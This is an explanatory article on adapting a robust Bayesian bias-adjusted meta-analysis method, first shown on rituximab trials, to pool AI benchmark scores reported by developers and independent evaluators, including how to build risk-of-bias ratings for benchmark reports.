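# Can robust Bayesian meta-analysis pool AI benchmark scores reported by developers?

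## Why is it hard to combine benchmark scores that developers report themselves?

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining several studies of the same question when some may be biased by an unknown amount. *A Robust Bayesian Bias-Adjusted Random Effects Model for Consideration of Uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of it for clinical trials. Readers of AI benchmark scores have a similar problem. Several organisations may publish different scores for the same model on the same test, and often one of those organisations built the model.

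A benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers share to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, gives roughly this definition. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems. The model writes code for each problem, and a suite of tests checks whether the code works.

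A benchmark score depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, which is the tester's choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading code. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public code packages for the benchmark GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, ranged from 0 to 1. Even the two packages from the same developer, OpenAI, differed from each other.

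### Who publishes scores, and who needs one number

Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model and use them in marketing. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Here, a "report" means one published score for one model on one benchmark, and it corresponds to a single study in a medical meta-analysis.

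Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored 88% on GPQA Diamond. An independent laboratory gets 84%, and a smaller group that ran only about 50 of the questions gets 78%. A company choosing between models, or an official deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, wants one estimate and some idea of how far off it might be. Using only the developer's figure ignores the other two measurements. A plain average of the three, 83.3%, gives the 50-question run as much weight as the full ones.

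Few benchmark scores have been reported by more than one party. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results covering 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Of those pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party, which leaves roughly 900 with anything to combine. Some apparent second reports are also copies. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews the technical papers behind 40 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Twenty-two of the papers took some or all of their comparison scores from elsewhere, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. A copied score adds no information, so an analyst who counts it as an independent report will be too confident in the result.

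### Why reports disagree

Some of the disagreement between reported scores is sampling error, which is due to chance. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% correct on 198 questions, that is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone could plausibly put the score anywhere from 80% to 90%. Epoch AI ran an open model from OpenAI on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

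The formula treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. Every full report on GPQA Diamond uses the same sample, so part of the 2.5 points is common to all of them, and averaging more reports does not reduce it. Medical trials don't have this problem because each one recruits its own patients. Evaluators often run the benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results, but that reduces only the other part of the error, which comes from variation in the model's answers between runs.

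Other disagreement reflects real differences and would remain even if the test had a million questions. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solves more problems with one scaffold than with the other, so two reports can give different scores and both be correct. Statisticians call this spread in true results heterogeneity and write its standard deviation as τ.

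Bias is systematic error. Unlike chance error, it would leave the results wrong on average even if the study were repeated many times (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017, *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*). A developer who tries ten setups and publishes the best result has a biased score. So does one whose model was trained on the test questions, which is one form of contamination. Independent evaluators have biases too. When Epoch AI ran open models through commercial hosting services, some services returned empty or cut-off responses, or rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. An evaluator who marks these failures as wrong answers will publish a score that is too low.

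Whether a difference counts as heterogeneity or bias can depend on what the reader wants to know. If a developer tunes a scaffold to its own model, the score is a legitimate result from a different setup for a reader who wants to know what the model can do at its best, but it is inflated for a reader who is comparing several models. An analyst could sort such cases if developers documented their setups, but they mostly don't. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both a developer and an outside party had published scores. They checked whether each party reported the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. On average, the outside parties reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported 0.0%.

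The same researchers found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores diverged by more than 5%. This threshold makes no allowance for sampling error. Two runs with a standard error of 2.5 points each could differ by more than 5 points by chance up to about one time in six. The 94 cases reflect an unknown mix of chance, differences in setup and bias.

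### The weighted average

Meta-analysis is the standard way to combine studies in medicine. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that most meta-analysis methods are variations on a weighted average, which multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. The simplest version weights each study by 1/s², where s is the study's standard error, so more precise studies count for more. This version suits studies that all estimate the same true value.

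A random-effects meta-analysis drops that assumption and models each study as having its own true result. These true results vary around a common mean with standard deviation τ, and each study gets the weight 1/(s² + τ²). The three reports from the example show the difference. Their standard errors, rounded to simplify the arithmetic, are 2.5, 2.5 and 5 points, and the calculation treats their errors as independent.

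| Report | Score | s | Share of weight, τ = 0 | Share of weight, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 198 questions | 88 | 2.5 | 44% | 38% |
| Laboratory, 198 questions | 84 | 2.5 | 44% | 38% |
| Small group, 50 questions | 78 | 5 | 11% | 24% |
| Pooled score (standard error) | | | 85.1 (1.7) | 84.1 (3.5) |

With τ = 5, each full run gets a weight of 1/(6.25 + 25) = 0.032 and the small run gets 1/(25 + 25) = 0.020. The small run's share more than doubles because its imprecision matters less when setups differ by 5 points, and it still adds information about another setup. The standard error of the pooled score also doubles because it now accounts for differences between setups. The pooled score of 84.1 is an average over setups, and no particular setup need produce it.

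The value of τ was an assumption here. An analyst would normally estimate it from the scatter of the reports, but three reports give little information about scatter. The DerSimonian-Laird estimator, the simplest in common use, gives 2.7 for these scores, and a fourth report could easily change that estimate a lot. Deeks and colleagues warn that estimates of heterogeneity are poor when there are few studies. More importantly for developers' scores, they also warn that when studies are biased, the random-effects average is right only if the biases are symmetrical, some too high and some too low, and they consider that unlikely even in medicine.

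### What medical reviewers do with doubtful studies

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, asks its reviewers to judge the risk of bias in every trial they include. It uses the word "risk" because a flawed trial may still get the right answer by chance. Reviewers judge each domain, or way in which a trial can mislead, separately. The original tool, which Higgins and colleagues describe, has seven domains. Two cover whether patients were assigned to treatments in a truly random sequence and whether the people recruiting them could foresee it. Two more cover the blinding of patients and staff and the blinding of those who assess the outcome. The other three cover missing data, selective reporting of results, and any other source of bias.

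Reviewers rate the risk in each domain as low, unclear or high and give their reason. "Unclear" often means that the trial report gives too little detail to tell. Evidence from past trials suggests that unclear reporting goes with exaggerated results. A 1995 study found that trials exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio, a measure of its effect, by 41% when concealment of the assignment sequence was inadequate and by 30% when it was unclear. The handbook discourages reviewers from combining the ratings into one quality score, since there is no good evidence for how much each domain should count.

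*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes RoB 2, the successor to this tool. RoB 2 has five domains, replaces the rating "unclear" with "some concerns", and lets reviewers record the expected direction of a bias. Cochrane prefers RoB 2 but still accepts the original, and the 2022 method starts from the original's ratings.

Raices Cruz and colleagues list three options for handling a study that rates badly, one of which is to remove it. In the example, with τ = 5, removing the developer's report lowers the pooled score from 84.1 to 81.7 and raises its standard error from 3.5 to 4.4. If only the developer has reported scores, removal leaves nothing to pool. Reuel and colleagues put developer-only reporting at 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

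Another option is sensitivity analysis, which compares the results with and without the doubtful study. Here they differ by 2.4 points, which is how much the result depends on trusting the developer. The analysis doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the developer.

The remaining option is to keep the study and adjust for its bias, which requires knowing something about that bias. Outside evidence is sometimes available, though it is scarce. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a series of meta-analyses in which researchers corrected observational studies because separate research had found that the median one overstated the treatment effect by 30%. When there is no such evidence, analysts can ask experts. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes a procedure in which experts state how large they think each bias is, as a probability distribution, and the analyst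 then averages across them to represent a "typical" expert. Averaging produces a single usable answer but hides how far the experts disagreed.

### What "robust" means

Adjustments of this kind fit naturally into Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states a belief as a probability distribution (the prior) and uses data to revise it (the posterior). Suppose an analyst expects a new model to score about 80, based on the developer's previous model, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer then reports a score of 88, with a standard error of 2.5. The posterior mean is again a weighted average, with weight 1/25 on the prior and 1/6.25 on the report. It comes to 86.4, and the posterior standard deviation is 2.2. For simplicity, this example assumes that the report is unbiased.

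A colleague might have started from 75 or 85 with as good a reason, and the posterior would then centre on 85.4 or 87.4. A robust Bayesian analysis keeps every prior that the analyst cannot rule out, computes the posterior for each, and reports the smallest and largest values as bounds, here 85.4 and 87.4. The expected score is above 85 under every prior, so the choice of prior doesn't affect a decision that depends on that threshold. Whether the expected score is above 87 does depend on the prior, which an analysis with a single prior would not show. Raices Cruz and colleagues apply the same idea to the bias in each study, varying its possible size within ranges that they derive from the low, unclear and high ratings.

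"Robust" also has another meaning in this field. *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* documents the RoBMA software package, which fits 36 models and averages them, weighting each by its probability given the data. The models differ in whether they include an effect, heterogeneity and publication bias (the tendency of journals to print striking results). The package produces one averaged answer, whereas the 2022 method reports the range of answers without averaging them.

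The 2022 method was designed for trials, on the assumption that bias was no more likely to favour the treatment than the control. But a company that publishes a score for its own model wants the score to be high. Can the published method still pool developer-reported scores, and if not, what would have to change?

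## How does the method turn low, unclear and high risk into bounds?

The method starts with a rating of low, unclear or high risk for each study in each domain. The analyst turns each rating into a range for a number called study quality, q, which sets how large a study's bias could be. The analyst then runs an ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis for many combinations of values from those ranges and keeps the smallest and largest pooled results as the bounds. Raices Cruz and colleagues demonstrate this on four clinical trials of rituximab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

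### What the model assumes about one study

Every patient in the four trials took methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug. Some also received rituximab, and the rest received a placebo. After 24 weeks, researchers counted the patients who had improved by at least 50% on a scale from the American College of Rheumatology.

| Trial | Improved on placebo | Improved on rituximab | Log-odds ratio | Standard error |
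|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLEX | 10 of 201 | 80 of 298 | 1.95 | 0.35 |
| WA16291 | 5 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 1.64 | 0.58 |
| DANCER | 16 of 122 | 41 of 122 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| SERENE | 16 of 172 | 44 of 170 | 1.23 | 0.32 |

The log-odds ratio measures the size of the drug's effect. In REFLEX, 80 patients on rituximab improved and 218 did not, so the odds of improving were 80/218, or 0.37. The odds on placebo were 10/191, or 0.052. Rituximab therefore multiplied the odds by 7.0, and the log-odds ratio is the natural logarithm of 7.0, or 1.95. A log-odds ratio of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the drug multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The published model works from the patient counts, but the last two columns are enough to follow it. Benchmark reports have no placebo group, so an analyst would use the score itself, or its log-odds, in place of the log-odds ratio.

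The model splits each study's result into three parts:

δ = μ + θ + φ

Here δ is the result the study would give with an unlimited number of patients, so it excludes sampling error. μ is the overall effect the analyst wants to know. θ is the study's real difference from μ, perhaps because its patients were sicker than average, and φ is the study's bias.

Both θ and φ have normal distributions with a mean of zero. The variance of θ is τ², the square of the heterogeneity, and it is the same for every study. The variance of φ can differ between studies. The zero mean for φ expresses the assumption, doubtful for developers' scores, that bias favours neither side. The model treats θ and φ as independent, so their variances add:

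δ ~ Normal(μ, τ² + bias variance)

The trial results depend only on the sum of θ and φ. REFLEX found a larger effect than the other trials, and either unusual patients or a flaw in the trial could have produced the same counts. The analyst cannot tell which from the counts, and so has to supply the bias variance from outside the data. Raices Cruz and colleagues treat it as a fixed input rather than estimating it.

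The model adjusts only μ for bias. Its estimate of δ for a single trial still includes that trial's bias, so an analyst who applied the model to benchmark scores would get an adjusted pooled score but no corrected version of the developer's own figure.

### Study quality

Experts would find it hard to state a bias variance directly, especially on a logarithmic scale. The authors replace it with study quality, an idea they take from earlier bias models:

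q = τ² / (τ² + bias variance)

This is the share of the variance in δ that comes from genuine differences between studies. Dividing τ² by q gives back τ² + bias variance, so the model becomes

δ ~ Normal(μ, τ²/q)

and rearranging the definition gives the bias variance as τ²(1 − q)/q. The authors use three values of q as cut-offs between ratings. The last column below shows what these would mean for benchmark scores that genuinely differ between setups by τ = 5 percentage points.

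| q | Bias variance | Standard deviation of bias | The same, if τ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05τ² | 0.23τ | 1.1 points |
| 0.5 | τ² | τ | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 9τ² | 3τ | 15 points |

Once τ has a value, each q determines a complete prior distribution for the bias, so a set of q values gives a set of priors. With τ = 5, choosing q = 0.1 for a report means believing that its bias is most likely near zero but could plausibly reach 30 points in either direction. Choosing q = 0.95 means believing that the bias could plausibly reach only about 2 points.

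Quality is measured relative to τ. If τ were 1 point instead of 5, the bias of a report with q = 0.1 would have a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 15, even if nobody's opinion of the report had changed. The model therefore allows the smallest biases where studies agree most closely, regardless of why they agree.

A lower q gives a study less weight in the average, because the random-effects weight 1/(s² + τ²) becomes 1/(s² + τ²/q). In the earlier example, the three benchmark reports gave scores of 88 (the developer), 84 (a laboratory) and 78 (a small group), with τ fixed at 5. If an analyst trusts the two outside reports, each has q = 0.95. The analyst does not know how far to trust the developer's report, so its q could be high or low. At q = 0.95, its weight is 1/(6.25 + 26.3) = 0.031 and the pooled score is 84.1. At q = 0.1, its weight falls to 1/(6.25 + 250) = 0.004 and the pooled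 score is 82.1. The bounds are therefore 82.1 and 84.1. Leaving the developer's report out gave 81.7, so at q = 0.1 the report hardly affects the result.

### From ratings to a set of priors

The method has four rules for turning the ratings in one domain into a set of allowed q values. The paper uses six imaginary studies to illustrate them, two with a low risk of bias, two with an unclear risk and two with a high risk.

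1. Group the studies by rating.
2. Give all the low-risk studies the same q, and all the high-risk studies the same q.
3. Let each unclear study have its own q, anywhere between the high-risk value and the low-risk value.
4. Set ranges for the two shared values. The authors use 0.5 to 0.95 for low risk and 0.1 to 0.5 for high risk.

The combination (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) follows the rules. The combination (0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) breaks them because the two low-risk studies differ, and (0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) breaks them because an unclear study has a higher quality than the low-risk ones. An unclear study can reach 0.95 only if the low-risk studies are also at 0.95. These ordering constraints remove many combinations that the ranges alone would permit.

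Studies with the same q have the same bias variance, but the model draws the bias φ separately for each study, so two high-risk studies may err in opposite directions.

An "unclear" rating gives a study the widest range, from 0.1 to 0.95 if nothing else constrains it. The rating reflects missing information rather than middling quality, so the study could be among the best or the worst.

The paper calls the cut-offs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95 subjective. It uses 0.5 because that is halfway between 0 and 1 and is the point at which bias and genuine differences contribute equally to the variance. The lower limit is 0.1 partly because values very close to zero can cause numerical problems. The paper describes the resulting ranges as conservative, meaning wide, and suggests that research on many past meta-analyses could justify narrower ones.

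Such research exists, but it is hard to convert into values of q. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, by Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2020), describes a study of 228 meta-analyses whose reviewers had filled in risk-of-bias tables. Problems with randomisation and a lack of blinding were associated with effects about 10% too large on average. That figure is an average shift in one direction, whereas q describes how widely biases scatter around zero. To base the cut-offs on evidence, an analyst would need to know how much biases vary from trial to trial, relative to τ.

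*Robust analysis of uncertainty in scientific assessments* (Raices Cruz, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the method, relays three aims for building a set of priors. The bounds should be easy to calculate, the set should contain as many reasonable priors as possible, and it should correspond to judgments that experts can readily give. Some compromise between these aims is unavoidable. The risk-of-bias rules meet the third aim well because medical reviewers already produce the ratings. They also allow a great many priors, so calculating the bounds takes a lot of computation.

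### Why not use one wide prior?

An analyst who is unsure about q could instead put a probability distribution on it, the usual Bayesian treatment of an unknown quantity. A single analysis would then give one answer rather than the two that the set gives.

To see how the two approaches differ in the benchmark example, suppose the analyst gives the developer's report a 50% chance of having q = 0.95 and a 50% chance of having q = 0.1. Bayes' rule updates these chances using the three scores. Because 88 is not far from the other two scores, the chance of q = 0.95 rises to 63%, and the pooled score is 0.63 × 84.1 + 0.37 × 82.1, or about 83.3. This is a reasonable answer if the analyst believes in even odds. But if the 50% only meant "no idea", the 83.3 depends on a number the analyst made up, and readers can't tell this from the result. Reporting the bounds of 82.1 and 84.1 instead shows them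 how much the pooled score depends on the unknown q.

Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, put a single prior on quality and another on the probability that a study is biased. They analysed 76 studies of co-teaching, in which two or more teachers share a class. Two of the studies had a low risk of bias, 33 were unclear and 41 had a high risk. They decided at random, with even odds, whether to treat each unclear study as biased, and 17 of the 33 were treated that way. The results were highly sensitive to the prior on the probability of bias. Jung and Aloe attribute this to the problem that θ and φ present: the data contain little information for telling bias from heterogeneity, so the prior determines much of the answer. They recommend checking how the results change with the prior, which is what a robust analysis reports as its main result.

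Representing a belief by a set of probabilities has a longer history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability distribution and updates it separately when evidence arrives.

A single distribution can hide the difference between a known chance and an unknown one, as a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, while the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A single prior that treats blue and yellow alike gives blue a chance of 1/3 as well.

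Many people care about that difference. They would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. Someone who believes only that the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3 can make both choices consistently by avoiding bets with unknown odds. Some later experiments found this pattern of choices to be rarer than psychologists had thought, but the distinction between known and unknown odds does not depend on how common the pattern is. A rating of "low" is closer to the known number of red marbles, and "unclear" is closer to the unknown mix of blue and yellow.

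Economists and philosophers have proposed versions of the idea since at least John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits the popularity of the name to the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed the idea into a full theory of statistics. Raices Cruz builds on Walley's theory and therefore regards the bounds as more than a sensitivity analysis. An ordinary sensitivity analysis has one main result and uses the others to check it, whereas in Walley's approach the whole set expresses the analyst's belief and no member is preferred.

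Unlike a single prior, a set gives the analyst no way to express that some values of q are more plausible than others, so an extreme combination of qualities counts as much as a moderate one. When there is good evidence about the size of biases, a single prior makes better use of it. Raices Cruz and colleagues accept this limitation and propose their method as a coarse first step. If the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the analyst can follow it with a more detailed assessment of bias, including a precise prior.

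### Searching for the extremes

The smallest and largest answers have no simple formula, so the method uses a computer simulation, Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw a large sample from the posterior distribution for each combination of q values. Each sample is used to estimate the mean of μ, its 5th percentile, and the probability that μ is greater than 1. The bounds on each quantity are its smallest and largest values across all the runs.

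When all four trials are unclear, each trial's quality can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95. The method uses ten evenly spaced values for each trial, which gives 10,000 combinations. When the ratings are mixed, many of these combinations would break the ordering constraints, so the method instead lists the corners of the allowed set, such as (0.50, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95), and takes weighted averages of them. These averages also obey the constraints.

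Checking only the corners would be quicker but could miss the true bounds. With all trials unclear, the lowest mean came from q = (0.10, 0.10, 0.76, 0.95), which is not a corner because 0.76 is not an endpoint of its range. The combination that gives the lowest mean may also differ from the one that gives the lowest probability of exceeding a threshold, so an analyst can't rely on one worst case for every question.

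Each additional unclear study multiplies the number of runs by ten. Six unclear reports would need a million runs, which at ten seconds each would take about 116 days on a single processor. Raices Cruz's thesis describes a faster search, iterative importance sampling, which reweights the draws from one simulation to approximate the results for other priors, so each prior doesn't need a fresh simulation. Raices Cruz tested it on a meta-analysis of lake restoration and notes that it still needs testing on more complex models.

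The search holds the other inputs fixed, with a single, deliberately vague prior on each of μ, the success rate in each placebo group and τ². The bounds therefore reflect only uncertainty about bias. Four trials provide little information about τ, so a different vague prior on τ² could also change the result. An analyst with three or four benchmark reports would face the same problem and could deal with it by varying that prior too.

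### What happened to the rituximab result

The ratings came from a Cochrane review of the drug. The review covered six domains and rated no trial at high risk of bias in any of them. Each domain was first analysed separately, as if it were the only possible source of bias.

| Domain | Ratings | Runs | Mean of μ | Lowest 2.5th percentile | Probability that μ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | | 1.47 | 0.89 | 0.998 (as printed) |
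| Random sequence; concealment of assignment | All unclear | 10,000 | 1.33–1.65 | 0.63 | 0.886–0.983 |
| Blinding of patients and staff | REFLEX and WA16291 low, others unclear | 736 | 1.46–1.63 | 0.82 | 0.945–0.982 |
| Missing data | REFLEX unclear, others low | 286 | 1.35–1.48 | 0.74 | 0.902–0.956 |
| Selective reporting; other bias | All low | 10 | 1.46–1.48 | 0.84 | 0.945–0.955 |
| All six combined | Mixed | 839 | 1.36–1.64 | 0.63 | 0.905–0.982 |

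The unadjusted mean of 1.47 corresponds to multiplying the odds of improvement by about 4.3. If all four trials have an unclear risk of bias, the factor could be anywhere from 3.8 to 5.2. The lowest 2.5th percentile in the table, 0.63, is well above zero. The paper concludes that the evidence in favour of rituximab remains strong under any of the biases in the set it considers.

A hand calculation shows where the range from 1.33 to 1.65 comes from. With τ fixed at 0.3, the ordinary weighted average of the four log-odds ratios is 1.47, the same as the published mean. The next table changes the weights to match the qualities that gave the upper and lower bounds.

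| Trial | Log-odds ratio | Weight, no adjustment | q at upper bound | Weight | q at lower bound | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLEX | 1.95 | 27% | 0.95 | 52% | 0.10 | 9% |
| WA16291 | 1.64 | 14% | 0.86 | 26% | 0.10 | 7% |
| DANCER | 1.21 | 29% | 0.10 | 11% | 0.76 | 39% |
| SERENE | 1.23 | 30% | 0.10 | 11% | 0.95 | 45% |
| Weighted average | | 1.47 | | 1.71 | | 1.31 |

The upper bound gives more weight to the two trials with large effects and less to the two with small ones. The lower bound does the opposite. The hand calculation slightly overshoots the published bounds because it keeps τ at 0.3, whereas the full model re-estimates τ for every combination. Both calculations change the average only by shifting weight among the four results.

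This also explains the mixed ratings. In the blinding domain, the unclear trials are DANCER and SERENE, which found the smallest effects, so doubting them can raise the mean to 1.63 but hardly lower it. For missing data, the only unclear trial is REFLEX, which found the largest effect, so doubting it can lower the mean to 1.35. The adjustment moves the pooled result away from the doubtful studies, so it can make a treatment look better when those studies found small effects.

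When all the trials have a low risk, the mean barely changes because they share one q. This gives δ the same variance, τ²/q, in every trial. The data determine that total variance, so if q is lower, the model estimates a smaller τ² and the weights stay almost the same. Only the scale of the vague prior on τ² changes. The small difference between 1.471 with no adjustment and 1.478 at a shared q of 0.9 is probably simulation error.

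The same algebra would apply if all four trials had a high risk of bias, since they too would share one q. The value of τ would still affect the weights a little, but the weighted average of these four trials lies between about 1.46 and 1.51 whatever τ is. Rating all four trials high-risk would mainly widen the interval around the mean. With q = 0.1 for every trial, the 5th percentile of μ falls from 1.029 without adjustment to 0.847. Oddly, four "high" ratings can hardly move the mean, although four "unclear" ratings can move it by 0.18, because high-risk studies must share one quality.

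Raices Cruz and colleagues wrongly give the unadjusted probability that μ exceeds 1 as 0.998, both in their preprint and in the results table and discussion of the published version. The unadjusted 2.5th percentile is 0.89 and the 5th is 1.029, so between 2.5% and 5% of the probability lies below 1, and the correct figure must be between 0.95 and 0.975. Interpolating gives about 0.956, close to the highest value in the all-low row (0.955), where the model is nearly identical. The printed 0.998 may be the probability of exceeding a lower threshold, such as 0.

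The mistake doesn't affect the bounds, but it exaggerates the effect of the adjustment. The discussion compares 0.998 with the lower bound of 0.886, a fall of 11 percentage points. From 0.956, the fall is 7 points, and the unadjusted result is only just above the 95% certainty used as an example of a requirement for approval.

### Combining the domains

A trial can be weak in several ways at once, so the separate analyses don't show how far to trust it overall. For that, the method compares the trials with one another. It doesn't add the ratings up into a score, a practice Cochrane's handbook discourages.

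WA16291 has the best record of the four trials, with low-risk ratings in four domains and unclear ratings in two, so the method sets its quality at least as high as that of every other trial. DANCER and SERENE have identical ratings, with three unclear each, so they have equal quality. REFLEX also has three unclear ratings, but one of them is for missing data where DANCER and SERENE have one for blinding. Ranking REFLEX against those two would require deciding which problem is worse, so the method allows its quality to be higher or lower than theirs. All the qualities lie between 0.1 and 0.95.

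These comparisons narrow the range for the mean only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.65 when every trial is unclear to 1.36 to 1.64. The ranking rules out REFLEX being better than WA16291, for example, but it still allows REFLEX to be very good while DANCER and SERENE are very bad. The combined analysis also gives each trial a single q instead of a separate bias for each domain, so two serious flaws can lead to a larger bias than one only through the trial's place in the ranking.

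The analysis that treats every study as unclear needs no ratings, because its set contains every combination that any ratings could produce. The paper recommends it as a quick first check. If a conclusion holds across those bounds, no risk-of-bias table could overturn it within this model and these cut-offs. If it does not hold, the analyst needs ratings that separate the studies. The paper also notes that using several domains requires clear guidance on how to rank studies and which domains to put first.

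## What would a risk-of-bias table for benchmark reports contain?

The rituximab analysis began with ratings that Cochrane's reviewers had already made. Benchmark reports have no such ratings, so an analyst would have to build the table first. The method of Raices Cruz and colleagues works with any risk-of-bias table, as long as the analyst chooses the categories, sets a range of q for each category and assigns each study to one. For benchmarks, the analyst must also decide what corresponds to a trial, its patients and its control group.

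### What counts as a study

In the table, a benchmark report takes the place of a trial, but only if its publisher ran the test. *The novelty exposed* reviews 40 papers, 22 of which contain copied scores, and this rule excludes those scores. Its sample left out models with no linked paper, which are the least documented. Two AI models coded the papers, and a script checked their quotations, but no human did. Even if the count of 22 is somewhat off, an analyst needs to trace every score to the party that ran the test and include it only once.

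Evaluators also publish several scores for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at every reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on an answer. These scores share an evaluator, a set of questions and probably most of the code. The 2022 model draws each study's bias separately and does not account for the correlation between repeated trials of one study. The safest choice is to treat all of one evaluator's scores for a model on a benchmark as a single report, and to pick the setting closest to the reader's question before looking at the results.

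Questions take the place of patients, and here the analogy is weak, because a rerun puts the same questions to the model again. Suppose a model always answers 80% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, always misses 10%, and gets the remaining 10% right half the time. Its expected score is 85%. If an evaluator averages k runs, the squared standard error is

(variance between questions)/198 + (variance within questions)/(198 × k)

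which here is 0.1025/198 + 0.025/(198 × k). One run gives a standard error of 2.5 points and 32 runs give 2.3, so the extra runs hardly help. An analyst who entered all 6,336 answers into the published model as if they came from separate patients would get 0.45 points, which is five times too small.

A reader who cares only about these 198 questions can drop the first term. The standard error after 32 runs is then 0.2 points, so 0.45 is too large. The number of answers gives the wrong precision in both cases, so the analyst should calculate a standard error that fits the research question and supply it directly.

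### What replaces the control group

In a trial, the control group and the treated group share the same local conditions. If one hospital's patients recover easily, they also do so on placebo, so comparing the two groups within each hospital removes much of the difference between hospitals. The 2022 model has a separate baseline, β, for each trial. The log-odds of improving are β on placebo and β + δ on the drug, and only δ goes into the pooled average.

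An evaluator can create the same structure by running a second, widely available model under the same setup. This reference model supplies β, and δ is the new model's advantage over it. The next table adds invented reference-model scores to the three reports from the earlier example.

| Report | New model | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| Laboratory | 84 | 78 | 6 |
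| Small group | 78 | 70 | 8 |

The raw scores spread over 10 points and the gaps over 2, because a generous prompt or a strict grader affects both models. The gap can also be more precise than the separate scores suggest. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 3.5. But both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2.

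The gap removes only what affects both models equally. If the developer tuned its prompts for the new model but ran the reference model with default ones, the gap would include the benefit of the tuning. A rival's model is a poor reference because the developer has a reason to make it look weak. Copied scores are worse because they come from a different setup. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compiled scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Anthropic reported scores of 84.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 82.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4, but that figure came from OpenAI's launch materials and used OpenAI's own tool, Codex CLI. The 1.6-point gap between the Claude models comes from one evaluator, whereas the 0.9-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also includes the difference between two companies'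 setups.

Only eight of the 40 papers in *The novelty exposed* reran the models they compared against under one setup. One of the eight was the paper on Mistral 7B, whose developers reran every comparison model through their own evaluation code. For most of the sample, then, an analyst could not use the published comparison to separate differences between models from differences in setup.

Log-odds measure gaps between scores better than percentage points do when the scores approach 100. In the same table, Fable 5 scores 95.0 on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scores 88.6. That 6.4-point gap means Fable 5's odds of solving a problem are 2.4 times those of Opus 4.8. The same gap between 50.0 and 56.4 would mean odds only 1.3 times as high.

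For a company choosing between two models, the gap is more useful than the raw score because it measures which model is better and by how much. An official checking whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold needs the raw score. Gaps can be pooled only if at least two evaluators have run the same reference model. Otherwise, the analyst has to pool raw scores and accept a larger τ.

### Existing tools

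The closest published tool is *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), which covers studies where people judge a language model's answers to medical questions. Its developers searched PubMed three times in 2025 and found no earlier risk-of-bias tool for such studies. They drafted a list of possible biases and revised it with a panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and patients. The tool's five domains are the questions, the reference answers, the model's answers, the human evaluators and the outcomes. Raters mark each of nine subdomains as low, unclear or high risk, so the ratings would fit the 2022 method directly.

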